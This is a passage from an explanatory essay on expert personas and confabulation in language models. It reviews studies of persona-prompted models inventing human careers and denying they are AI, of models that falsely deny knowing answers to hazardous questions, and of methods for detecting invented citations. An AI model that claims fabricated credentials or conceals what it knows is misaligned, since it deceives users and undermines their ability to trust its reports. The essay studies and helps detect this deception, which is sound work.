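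The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average than the originals on questions with no added emotional context or mistaken belief. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 points for trivia. When users said they were sad, the average increase was 11.9 points. The paper's summary gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points.

The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and four of the five scored about as well after the training as before. A developer who used only that test would have missed most of the harm. Developers could miss harm from expert personas in the same way, since most of the evidence that these personas are harmless comes from multiple-choice questions.

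The results for warmth do not carry over directly to expertise. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies in a "cold" style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral), and the change in errors ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. A clinical expert probably sounds more like the cold models than the warm ones. The warmth study also counted all wrong answers together, including agreement with a user's mistake, without separating out invented details.

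A confident tone can mislead users even if the answers stay the same. A model playing an expert may also invent a career for itself, adding false details that it would have no reason to give as a plain assistant.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would give the same model the same questions under different system prompts. One prompt would set no persona, another would say only "You are a cardiologist", and a third would add thirty years of experience. A fourth, as long as the third, would contain irrelevant details, to show whether any extra text has the same effect. A fifth could describe a cardiologist who knows everything, like the "omniscient research librarian", because claiming expertise is different from claiming to know every answer. Each prompt would appear with and without a sentence allowing the model to say it doesn't know.

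Naboulsi's questions are a good template. He wrote 300 about well-known works, 300 about real but rarely cited works, and 300 for which no correct citation exists. For the last group, he searched four indexes for similar titles and rejected any question that matched a real work, even partially. The researchers would need to check separately which of the real works the network encodes, using several wordings and personas, because the network may encode a work but fail to recall it under one prompt.

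For each response, researchers would record whether the model declined, how many specifics it gave and how many of these matched a real source. Independent raters could score the response's tone. If the persona mainly draws out knowledge, the model should correctly answer more questions about obscure works but invent no more answers to the impossible questions. If it mainly discourages abstention, the model should decline fewer of the impossible questions. If it mainly adds detail, the model should decline as often as it does without the persona but invent more specifics in the answers it gives.

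The experiment would need more questions than Naboulsi used to detect a small effect. If a model invents a citation for about half of the 300 impossible questions, and answers under the two prompts are treated as independent, the difference between the prompts would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With 2,000 questions, the margin would be about 3 points.

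## Claimed credentials and confident wording as signs of knowledge

A reader might believe the cardiologist's 23% without looking up the trial because the speaker claims thirty years of experience and gives the figure without hesitation. In a human doctor, both would be some evidence of knowledge. Medical training gives doctors their titles and much of their knowledge, so the title is evidence of the knowledge. The chatbot's title comes from the system prompt, while any knowledge of the trial comes from the training text, so the company could have given the same network a different profession.

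The prompt also fixes the title before the user asks anything. The cardiologist will claim thirty years of experience whether or not the weights hold the trial's result, so

P(claims experience | encoded) ÷ P(claims experience | not encoded) = 1,

and the claim should leave the user's odds where they were. An exception would be a company that tests its models on cardiology and gives the title only to those that pass.

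### Invented careers

A user might ask a model with a cardiologist persona where it trained. Diep (2026), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked similar questions of 16 open-weight models ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters. Four system prompts gave the model a human profession and two did not. Each conversation included the same four questions: how the model acquired its expertise, where its ability to reason came from, what its limits were, and how it knew that its account of its own thinking was accurate.

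Running 50 conversations for each model and prompt produced 19,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that the speaker was an AI. Its judgments matched Diep's labels on 168 of the 177 responses that allowed a comparison.

| System prompt | Acknowledged being an AI, first question | Acknowledged being an AI, all four questions |
|---|---|---|
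| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The average across the four professions was 36.2%. It ranged from 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and model size explained very little of the variation.

Some models made up entire careers. Playing a neurosurgeon, Llama 4 Scout described a medical degree, a six-year residency, several fellowships and thousands of operations, and explained how years of practice had changed its brain. It also admitted to uncertainty and limits in the same conversation, so a modest tone does not show that a claimed background is real. By contrast, Qwen3 235B, playing a financial adviser, began by explaining that it was not a human adviser and had learned from financial texts.

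The prompts encouraged these stories. Diep's neurosurgeon prompt described someone "renowned", with 25 years of experience at top medical centres, so the model added only the residency and fellowships. The financial adviser prompt described someone who had merely helped hundreds of clients, which may be why that persona admitted to being an AI more often.

The judge checked only whether a response acknowledged being an AI. The other 63.8% of responses did not, but not all of them contained invented credentials. For example, a neurosurgeon persona that answered the question about limits by saying that medicine changes quickly would fall in this group without having claimed anything false. Diep did not measure how often the models invented a qualification.

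In a second experiment, Diep kept the neurosurgeon persona and changed the instructions. With the original prompt, the models acknowledged being an AI in 22.7% of responses. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised this only to 26.2%, but adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the models that they were "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The effect of the instruction to answer honestly if asked varied by model. Mistral Small 3.2 went from 0.5% to 90%, two Gemma 3 models barely changed, and Llama 4 Scout fell from 13.5% to 5.5%.

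An invented residency therefore differs from an invented trial, because the models could state the truth about themselves and nearly always did when no prompt gave them a profession. The false career came from the assigned character, much as the persona selection model would predict, and for many models one added sentence was enough to get a truthful answer. No such sentence can make a model recall a trial result that its weights do not hold. A company that adds Diep's sentence to its cardiologist prompt will probably get a more honest account of who is speaking, but the drug figures may be as unreliable as before.

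### Three meanings of confidence

"Confidence" can refer to the wording of a reply, a percentage stated in it, or a probability inside the network. Suppose a model is answering as a cardiologist, and the network gives "23%" a probability of 0.4 of coming next in the text. If the program happens to select it, the reply may state flatly that the drug reduced admissions by 23%. If the user then asks how sure the cardiologist is, the answer may be "95%". That figure is also generated text and need not match the 0.4.

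Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared the confidence that four models stated with the probabilities they assigned to their answers. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen option. They then showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale. The correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4, and the stated ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Even so, each measure helped predict which questions a model would decline to answer when it was allowed to.

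The researchers also pushed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the low extreme and 7.0% at the high extreme. Accuracy among the questions it answered fell slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%. But because it answered many more questions, right answers rose from about 20% to 50% of all questions, and wrong answers from about 14% to 43%. The researchers did not test personas, but if an expert persona raises confidence in the same way, it could greatly increase the number of false answers with little change in accuracy on the questions the model answers.

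Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested expert personas, though only for their effect on stated confidence. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o sets of ten multiple-choice science questions and asked how many they would get right. The models gave higher estimates when they played an expert than when they played a layperson, but their accuracy stayed about the same. These models are from 2024, but the result is what one would expect if the estimate describes the character, since an expert ought to do well on a science test.

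The gap between GPT-4o's stated confidence and its actual accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked. When the model gave its confidence along with each answer, the gap averaged about 23 points across nine combinations of subject and difficulty. When it estimated its score in a separate step, without answering, the gap averaged about 13 points.

Researchers can directly change the confidence percentage a model states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a 2026 experiment that raised or lowered a model's stated confidence by pushing its internal activity along one direction. The change was roughly proportional to the strength of the push. The model was only rating its confidence, not solving the problem, so the percentage could change without any change in the model's ability to answer.

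### More confidence in inventions?

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, expressed more confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. They asked the models 200 questions. Half had known answers, and the rest concerned people, diseases, events and papers that do not exist, or private and future matters that nobody could know. The reported AUROC was 0.28 to 0.36, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a user would do better by trusting the answers that the model was less sure of.

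The evidence for this is thin. Mason and Anand quote their question ("How confident are you in this answer?") but give no scale for the replies and no table of results. They also do not explain how they treated refusals, which could account for much of the effect.

The models handled 75.8% of the questions correctly, and declining an unanswerable question counted as correct. Even if every mistake was on an unanswerable question, the models would still have declined about half of those. A model that says a made-up syndrome does not exist, and adds that it is very confident, is correct. For their other signals, Mason and Anand compared all responses to answerable questions with all responses to unanswerable ones. If they did the same for stated confidence, these correct refusals would have counted as confident fabrications.

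Phrases such as "I'm not certain" were a weak guide to whether a response was fabricated. Fabricated responses tended to be longer, and length reached an AUROC of 0.63. No single feature of the text exceeded 0.70.

They also offer a proof that a model cannot always be honest if its reply depends only on the question. Imagine a question about a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto. In one world the study exists, and the honest reply gives its conclusion. In another it does not, and the honest reply is an abstention. If the model must give the honest reply with a probability of at least 1 − ε in both worlds, the two probabilities add up to at least

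2 × (1 − ε),

which is more than 1 whenever ε is below 0.5. The same model cannot meet both requirements.

The algebra is correct, but it holds the network fixed while the world changes. A network trained in a world where the study exists and other papers discuss it will have different weights from one trained in a world without the study. The proof therefore does not rule out that a model's expressed doubt tracks what it has learned. A second proof, about training, reaches the more worrying conclusion that trainers who cannot check an answer cannot reward it only when it is true.

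### When stated confidence is useful

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found almost the reverse of what Mason and Anand report. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 to answer trivia questions and state their confidence in each answer. On the 99 questions they kept after checking the answer key, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Claude.

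The two results may be compatible. The studies tested different models, and all of Meyer and colleagues' questions had answers, whereas half of Mason and Anand's did not. The high scores are also imprecise, because DeepSeek got only nine questions wrong and Claude eight. One more confident mistake could have lowered either score by about 0.1.

Meyer and colleagues then reworded the confidence question and had the models rate the same answers again. Between 4% and 9% of the ratings crossed an 80% threshold. They also had DeepSeek write short biographies and state its confidence in each claim. Its confidence averaged 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five it contradicted. A user reading one biography would probably not treat 83% as a warning.

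Training can make the numbers more meaningful. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to state a confidence p, between 0 and 1, after each answer. It earned a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. For an answer with a probability q of being right, the average reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²,

which is highest when p = q. If the cardiologist's 23% has a 40% chance of being right, then stating 40% earns 0.16 on average, while stating 90% loses 0.09.

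The average difference between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 38.3 points to 4.9, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's confidence ratings also helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their average squared error was 0.166, whereas stating 36% for every answer would also have made the difference small but given a squared error of about 0.23. According to the paper, the share of errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

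The same researchers trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty while it was still reasoning. The marker appeared with 58.7% of its wrong answers, up from 38.0% before training, but was still absent from about two in five. In a long reply, the marker could be more useful than a final confidence percentage because it can show which step is doubtful.

Both kinds of training need questions whose answers someone can check, so they do not remove the problem in Mason and Anand's second proof. They may still help with unchecked questions if the model learns a general habit of reporting its uncertainty. It is unknown whether the model would keep that habit under an expert persona, and Xu and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. For example, a model trained to give honest confidence percentages as an assistant might give higher percentages when playing a cardiologist.

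### Signals inside the network

Signals inside the network might be more reliable than what the character states. Mason and Anand favour token entropy, which measures how widely the network spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757, but the relationship reversed for citations, where invented ones had lower entropy than real ones.

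This is odd because a surname chosen from thousands of plausible ones should produce high entropy. The tokens after it, such as "et al." and the journal name, may be easy to predict, so averaging over the whole citation could hide the uncertainty about the surname. The paper also describes the entropy of fabrications in general as high in one place and low in another.

Probes trained on a model's internal activity do not always separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's probabilities do. Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's activity just before it answered. The probes had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the model's probabilities, and both are only a little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

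In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of knowledge that do not depend on a reply's wording. They used cases in which a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests had shown that it knew. In many of these lies, the model said only "I do not know the answer", which it also said honestly in reply to other questions.

In one approach, researchers had the model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average internal activity of the honest ones from that of the deceptive ones. The difference is a direction in the network's activity, and a reply's position along it serves as a lie score. In Llama 3.3 70B, a direction built from characters who hide their knowledge flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, because it mainly detected the wording of a denial.

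The other approach compared the model's activity on 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denial followed every question, so the wording of the reply could not account for the difference between the two groups. The table gives each approach's AUROC on lies and honest denials with matching wording. The last column gives the AUROC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

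| Model | Direction from known and unknowable questions | Best main role-play direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.721 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.550 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.624 | 0.622 |

The direction built from questions beat the random ones clearly in Llama and Mistral and narrowly in Qwen. It did not beat them in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence of each reply. Even in the models where it did better, the direction may partly reflect topic rather than knowledge, because the lies and honest denials answered different questions.

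These models denied something they knew, whereas a model confabulating as a cardiologist asserts something it has not learned. The closest test to that case used a model that its developers had fine-tuned to invent citations. The direction built from questions scored 0.239 on it, well below chance. The direction failed as a lie detector, but it treats signs of knowledge as signs of lying, and a model inventing a citation is not drawing on knowledge, so a reversed score is roughly what one would expect if the direction tracks knowledge. This reading is tentative, since the same direction also reversed on a different fine-tuned model, scoring 0.206, and the cause may be something else.

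A signal that works for the ordinary assistant may also work less well for the cardiologist. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at ICML in 2026, reports that the direction representing a trait such as assertiveness in a model changes with the persona, and that these changes affected how well probes worked and how steering altered behaviour. Researchers usually derive such directions from the default assistant, so they would need to test those directions again on each expert persona.

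Prompting a model with a persona barely changed the readings of the truth probe that Sturgeon and colleagues used, so signals of truth may be steadier than signals of character. However, the readings shifted a lot in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks.

### How readers respond to an authoritative voice

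People using a chat program normally see only the text, so its style may affect how much they trust the program. Diep cites a 2024 experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which an authoritative style increased trust, and a warning about possible inaccuracies did not reduce it. Diep also cites a 2026 study by Reani and colleagues on financial advice, which linked seeing the program as humanlike to trusting it. Neither study tested the effect of an invented medical career.

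Role-play can also make a program harder to predict. In a 2026 study, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, people predicted a role-playing persona's behaviour less accurately than a plain assistant's, both before and after chatting.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn from experience which assistants to trust. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The experiments did not vary the assistant's tone or credentials.

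When participants never learned the correct answers, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they relied on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. In another experiment that gave feedback, participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones (83% versus 65%). The person consulting the chatbot cardiologist gets no such feedback and could return for months without finding out that its figures were wrong.

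## Whether repeated samples agree

A user who never learns the right answers can still ask the cardiologist the same question again. In the game of twenty questions, regenerating the last reply sometimes produced a different object, a sign that the network had never chosen one. A user could likewise ask who ran the heart trial in several new conversations and compare the names. The reasoning behind this check has three steps:

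1. If the network encodes a fact, repeated samples will state that fact.
2. If it does not, many invented answers are about equally likely, so repeated samples will differ.
3. Disagreement among samples is therefore a sign of invention, and agreement is a sign of encoded knowledge.

A model given a cardiologist persona will probably sound certain in every sample, because the system prompt stays the same. But the confident tone doesn't determine which names the model generates, so ten confident replies may name ten different research teams.

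### How often guesses coincide

If the network gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that k samples all agree is

p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + p₃ᵏ + …

In the earlier example of an invented citation, no surname had a probability above 4%, so two samples would name the same lead author at most 4% of the time. If the network had encoded the trial and gave the right surname a probability of 95%, two samples would agree at least 90% of the time. Matching surnames would therefore multiply the odds that the network had encoded the trial by more than 22, and different surnames would cut those odds to about a tenth of their previous value.

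Other details are less useful because they are easier to guess. If the probability was 35% for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 25% for the *Lancet*, two invented citations would name the same journal at least 18% of the time. For the reduction in admissions, where the probabilities were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, two samples would agree 30% of the time. A user should therefore compare the authors before the journal or the percentage.

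A single odd answer in a large batch means little. Even if a model gives the right surname 95% of the time, ten samples would all agree only 60% of the time. Agreement also depends on temperature. At 0.5, two samples of the percentage would agree 39% of the time, and near zero they would almost always agree. Some services don't let users set the temperature, so they may not know how much agreement to expect from guessing alone.

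### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this reasoning into a test for whole passages. They contrast two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a network should strongly favour "footballer", but after "John Smith is a", many professions are plausible. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a passage at a temperature of 0.
2. It writes 20 more passages from the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
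3. For each sentence in the original passage, a model judges whether each of the 20 samples supports it. A yes scores 0, a no scores 1 and any other reply scores 0.5.
4. The average of the 20 scores is the sentence's inconsistency score.

If 18 of the 20 samples fail to support the sentence "Andersen led the trial", its score is 0.9.

The researchers tested SelfCheckGPT on 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, written by a version of GPT-3. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a random ranking would score 73 out of 100. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, compared with 83.2 for ranking sentences by the average probability GPT-3 gave its own tokens.

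That score was easier to reach because most of the sentences were false and some passages were entirely invented. When the researchers excluded those passages and looked only for entirely false sentences, the score was 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking.

They also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This barely improved detection of false sentences (93.6) but noticeably improved the ranking of whole passages by accuracy. Using four samples instead of 20 made little difference to that ranking.

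### Semantic entropy

Any such comparison has to recognise the same answer in different words. "Paris" and "It's Paris" agree, although a program that compares text would count them as different. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning:

1. The model answers the question ten times at a temperature of 1.
2. A second model checks whether each answer implies another and the other implies it back. Answers that pass in both directions go into the same cluster.
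3. The program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1.
4. It calculates the entropy, which is higher when the answers spread over more meanings.

The formula is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of probability in cluster c and the sum runs over all the clusters. When a service does not reveal token probabilities, p(c) can simply be the share of the samples in each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues found that this simpler version works about as well.

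Suppose a user asks the cardiologist ten times for the trial's authors:

| Ten sampled author lists | Calculation | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten the same | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Nine the same, one different | −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.33 |
| Clusters of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 | −(0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 1.83 |
| All ten different | −(10 × 0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

An entropy of 1.83 strongly suggests that the cardiologist is making up the authors, and 0.33 suggests that the network has learned something about them. But the formula doesn't measure accuracy, so ten identical lists score 0 whether they are right or wrong.

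The result also depends on how the program clusters the answers. "Andersen, Patel and Lindgren" implies "Andersen and others", but not the other way round, so a strict program would put them in separate clusters and report too much disagreement. This happened when Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998, and the method wrongly flagged a confabulation. The program can also group answers that differ. OATML, the Oxford group behind the method, describes a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, where the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

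Farquhar and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.687 and did worse when the test questions differed from its training questions.

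To check GPT-4's biographies, the researchers had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then had GPT-4 answer each question three more times. Regenerating each sentence would not have worked, because one version might describe a person's family and the next their job. Repeating the questions worked better than asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. All of these models are now several generations old.

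### Asking who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, applied the idea to citations. They took it from detectives, who question witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses can easily agree that a suspect was holding a gun, but if they make up a description of what he was holding, their details will probably differ.

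The researchers asked each of six models for five existing references on each of 200 computer science topics, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a search for its exact wording found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the other four models between 66.2% and 76.7%.

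They then asked the same model two kinds of question about each title:

- **Direct questions** asked whether the reference exists. The researchers used three wordings, drew ten replies to each and recorded the share that said yes.
- **Indirect questions** asked who wrote it. The researchers drew three replies in separate sessions, then had the model estimate the overlap between each pair of author lists, from 0 to 100%. A reply that was not a list of authors counted as no overlap.

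In one example, a model confirmed that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists. When asked who wrote it, the model named Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one reply and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. A model tends to say yes when asked whether a plausible title exists, but it has many more ways to contradict itself when it has to list authors.

For GPT-4, asking about authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878, and the simplest direct question scored 0.887. Asking about authors was the best single method for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model, but the researchers judged the checks ineffective for GPT-3 and the two smaller Llama models.

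Some invented titles passed the test because they resembled famous ones. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real textbook called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The answers were stable because the invented title strongly suggested one pair of names. This contradicts the assumption that many invented answers are about equally likely. For another invented title, two of the three replies named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on the subject.

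The test can also flag real papers, because a model may have learned a paper's title but not its authors. This is probably common, since Topaz and colleagues found that only about half of the references they verified had a fully correct author list. Comparing only first authors may work better, since models usually get those right.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that if a model can detect what it has made up, the problem may lie in how it generates text rather than in its training. A program could run the check and withhold any title that fails.

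### Disagreement without a missing fact

Samples can disagree even when the network has learned the fact. In some of Orgad and colleagues' tests, a probe could pick the right answer out of differing samples.

Answers also vary between samples when a model makes a mistake in working something out, as DeepSeek-V3's did in the letter-counting test by Kalai and colleagues. The disagreement correctly indicated an error, but the error did not come from a missing fact.

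A question can also have more than one right answer. If one trial set the heart drug's dose for older patients and another set it for younger ones, the samples might split evenly between the two real trials. The entropy would be 0.69, although neither answer is invented. A user can avoid this problem by giving a particular trial's title and asking for its authors.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

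The more serious objection is that wrong answers can agree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had each model answer a question once by greedy decoding and 15 more times at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing.

The study tested nine models on trivia and science questions. For some of the models, the table gives the number of errors on the trivia questions and the share of those errors that repeated sampling cannot expose.

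| Model | Same error every time | Error that varied | Share that never varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models made far fewer errors, but the reduction came from errors that varied between samples. The number of self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer, rose from the smallest models to the middle-sized ones and then fell only somewhat, so they made up nearly a third of the errors in the largest models. A user of a larger model will see fewer wrong answers, but repeating the question will expose a smaller share of them.

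Tan and colleagues then tested how well detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers. On errors that varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 and was below 0.5 in six of eight tests.

Much of that failure follows from the definition. The researchers selected errors for their lack of variation across samples, so a detector that measures variation could not identify them. Its score could fall below chance because some correct answers did vary a little, and the detector rated those as more likely to be wrong than the errors. The counts are more informative, because the definition did not require self-consistent errors to be common or to persist in larger models.

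Probes of the models' internal activity, which do not measure variation between samples, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on errors that varied but only 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones. The lower scores were still clearly better than chance, so the models' internal activity differed in some way between stable truths and stable falsehoods.

A self-consistent error may have several causes. One model always named aluminium as the lightest widely used structural metal, although the answer is magnesium. The same mistake appears on many web pages, so the model probably learned it from its training text. Another error, confusing a new moon with a full moon, may come from mixing up related ideas. GPT-4's repeated attribution of an invented book to Hillier and Lieberman was more like a confabulation in which one answer was much more likely than the others. Tan and colleagues offer these explanations only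 as case studies, because they could not inspect the training text.

### Reading a second model's activity

Tan and colleagues noticed that different models tend to repeat different errors. They took the questions on which Qwen2.5 7B made a self-consistent error and counted how often another model made the same one just as consistently. Across five other models, the overlap was 5% to 14% on trivia and 13% to 29% on science.

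They used this in what they call a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the second model's internal activity scores the answer. The program combines this with the score from a probe of the first model:

score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe,

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1, chosen on separate questions. With a probe trained on the same kind of questions, this improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all eight tests, by 0.015 to 0.082. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.792 to 0.866.

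Some of the gain comes from using a better-informed model. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan and colleagues report that on Qwen2.5 7B's errors in science, the first model's probe scored 0.825 and a probe of the second model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.874. Combining the two raised the score only to 0.879. When the second model was Qwen2.5 72B, the best value of λ was 1, which means the combined score did not use the first model at all.

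Small models also helped, which is better evidence that combining models with different errors is useful. A probe of Llama 3.2 3B alone scored 0.813, slightly below the first model's own probe, but the two together scored 0.845.

The method needs access to the second model's internal activity and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. A developer could therefore use it to screen the cardiologist's replies, but a user with only a chat window could not.

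### Results from 2026

Recent tests suggest that agreement has become a weaker sign of correctness in some strong models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from three versions of GPT-4.1. They used doctoral-level science questions with four options and competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and ran each question 50 times. Agreement correlated positively with a correct majority answer in all 12 comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.59.

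The full GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other most, but their agreement was the least useful sign of a correct answer. On 77% of the science results, at least 80% of its samples chose the same option. The majority answer was right for 52% of those results, compared with 48% of all the science results, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was more useful for GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its majority answer was right for 72% of the results with strong agreement, compared with 58% of all the science results.

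Ding suggests, but did not test, that post-training may concentrate probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. If this also happens with citations, an invented surname with a 4% chance before post-training might become much more likely afterwards. An exploratory check on three Claude models found a similar pattern. But part of the agreement in the science test came from a preference for options in certain positions, which would not arise when a model writes its own answer.

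*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports even stronger agreement on a law school admission test. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all five samples on 97.4% of 77 questions, and the leading models generally repeated their few errors in every sample. The questions test reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence about how a model invents names.

The trivia test by Meyer and colleagues is closer to the cardiologist's case, although the models did not play experts. They compared each answer with three more samples from the same model. This agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.765 for DeepSeek Flash, well below the AUROCs for the models' own stated confidence. Two of Claude's eight errors and four of DeepSeek's nine appeared in all three extra samples. With three samples, though, the score can take only four values, so many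 right and wrong answers tie.

The share of stable errors depends on the model and the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's errors on one set of factual questions were identical in all ten samples. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, which would make the remaining errors easier to catch.

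Combining agreement with other signals may help. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.595, and an approximation of SelfCheckGPT had 0.579. A detector using 31 features, including semantic entropy and the stability of answers to reworded questions, reached 0.825 in its best run.

Repetition still seems useful for checking citations. Naser ran his prompts three times on each of ten models and found that 88.9% of the references a model gave at least twice were real. Of the references that at least three models gave, 95.6% were real. Many recurring references are probably famous papers, so a user who relies on this filter may discard real but obscure ones. If the cardiologist's trial set the standard dose, it should be well known enough to recur.

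### The cost of asking again

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computing as a single answer, because a model has to compare the samples as well as write them. The group considers about five samples enough. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher quoted by Scientific American, thought it worthwhile to "pay a little extra" to avoid errors. SelfCheckGPT can take more computing, since checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 samples requires 160 comparisons.

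Agrawal and colleagues' GPT-4 tests cost about $74 for 1,000 titles, or roughly 7 cents each. They called the method impractically expensive, but that price seems cheap for checking a medical citation, where a mistake could affect someone's treatment.

A user can do a rough version of this test by hand by asking for the trial's authors in three new conversations. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier reply becomes part of its input, so it may repeat that answer. Three different lead authors would be a good reason to distrust both the citation and the 23%. If all three replies name Andersen, the trial is more likely to be real, but the percentage still needs to be checked separately.

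## Whether an answer survives rewording and a change of persona

Suppose a user asks "Who led the trial that set the usual dose?" in ten new conversations, and the cardiologist nearly always names Andersen. The user then asks "Which researcher ran the study behind the standard starting dose?" in ten more, and the cardiologist nearly always names Patel. Either set of answers would pass a repeated-sampling test, but together they show that the name depends on how the question is phrased.

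The network might give Andersen a probability of 95% and Patel 5% after the first wording, and the reverse after the second. Two answers to the same wording would then match 90.5% of the time, but two answers to different wordings would match only 9.5% of the time. Most wordings should lead to the same name if the weights hold it. Otherwise, the name depends on what the surrounding words make likely, so rewording the question can change it.

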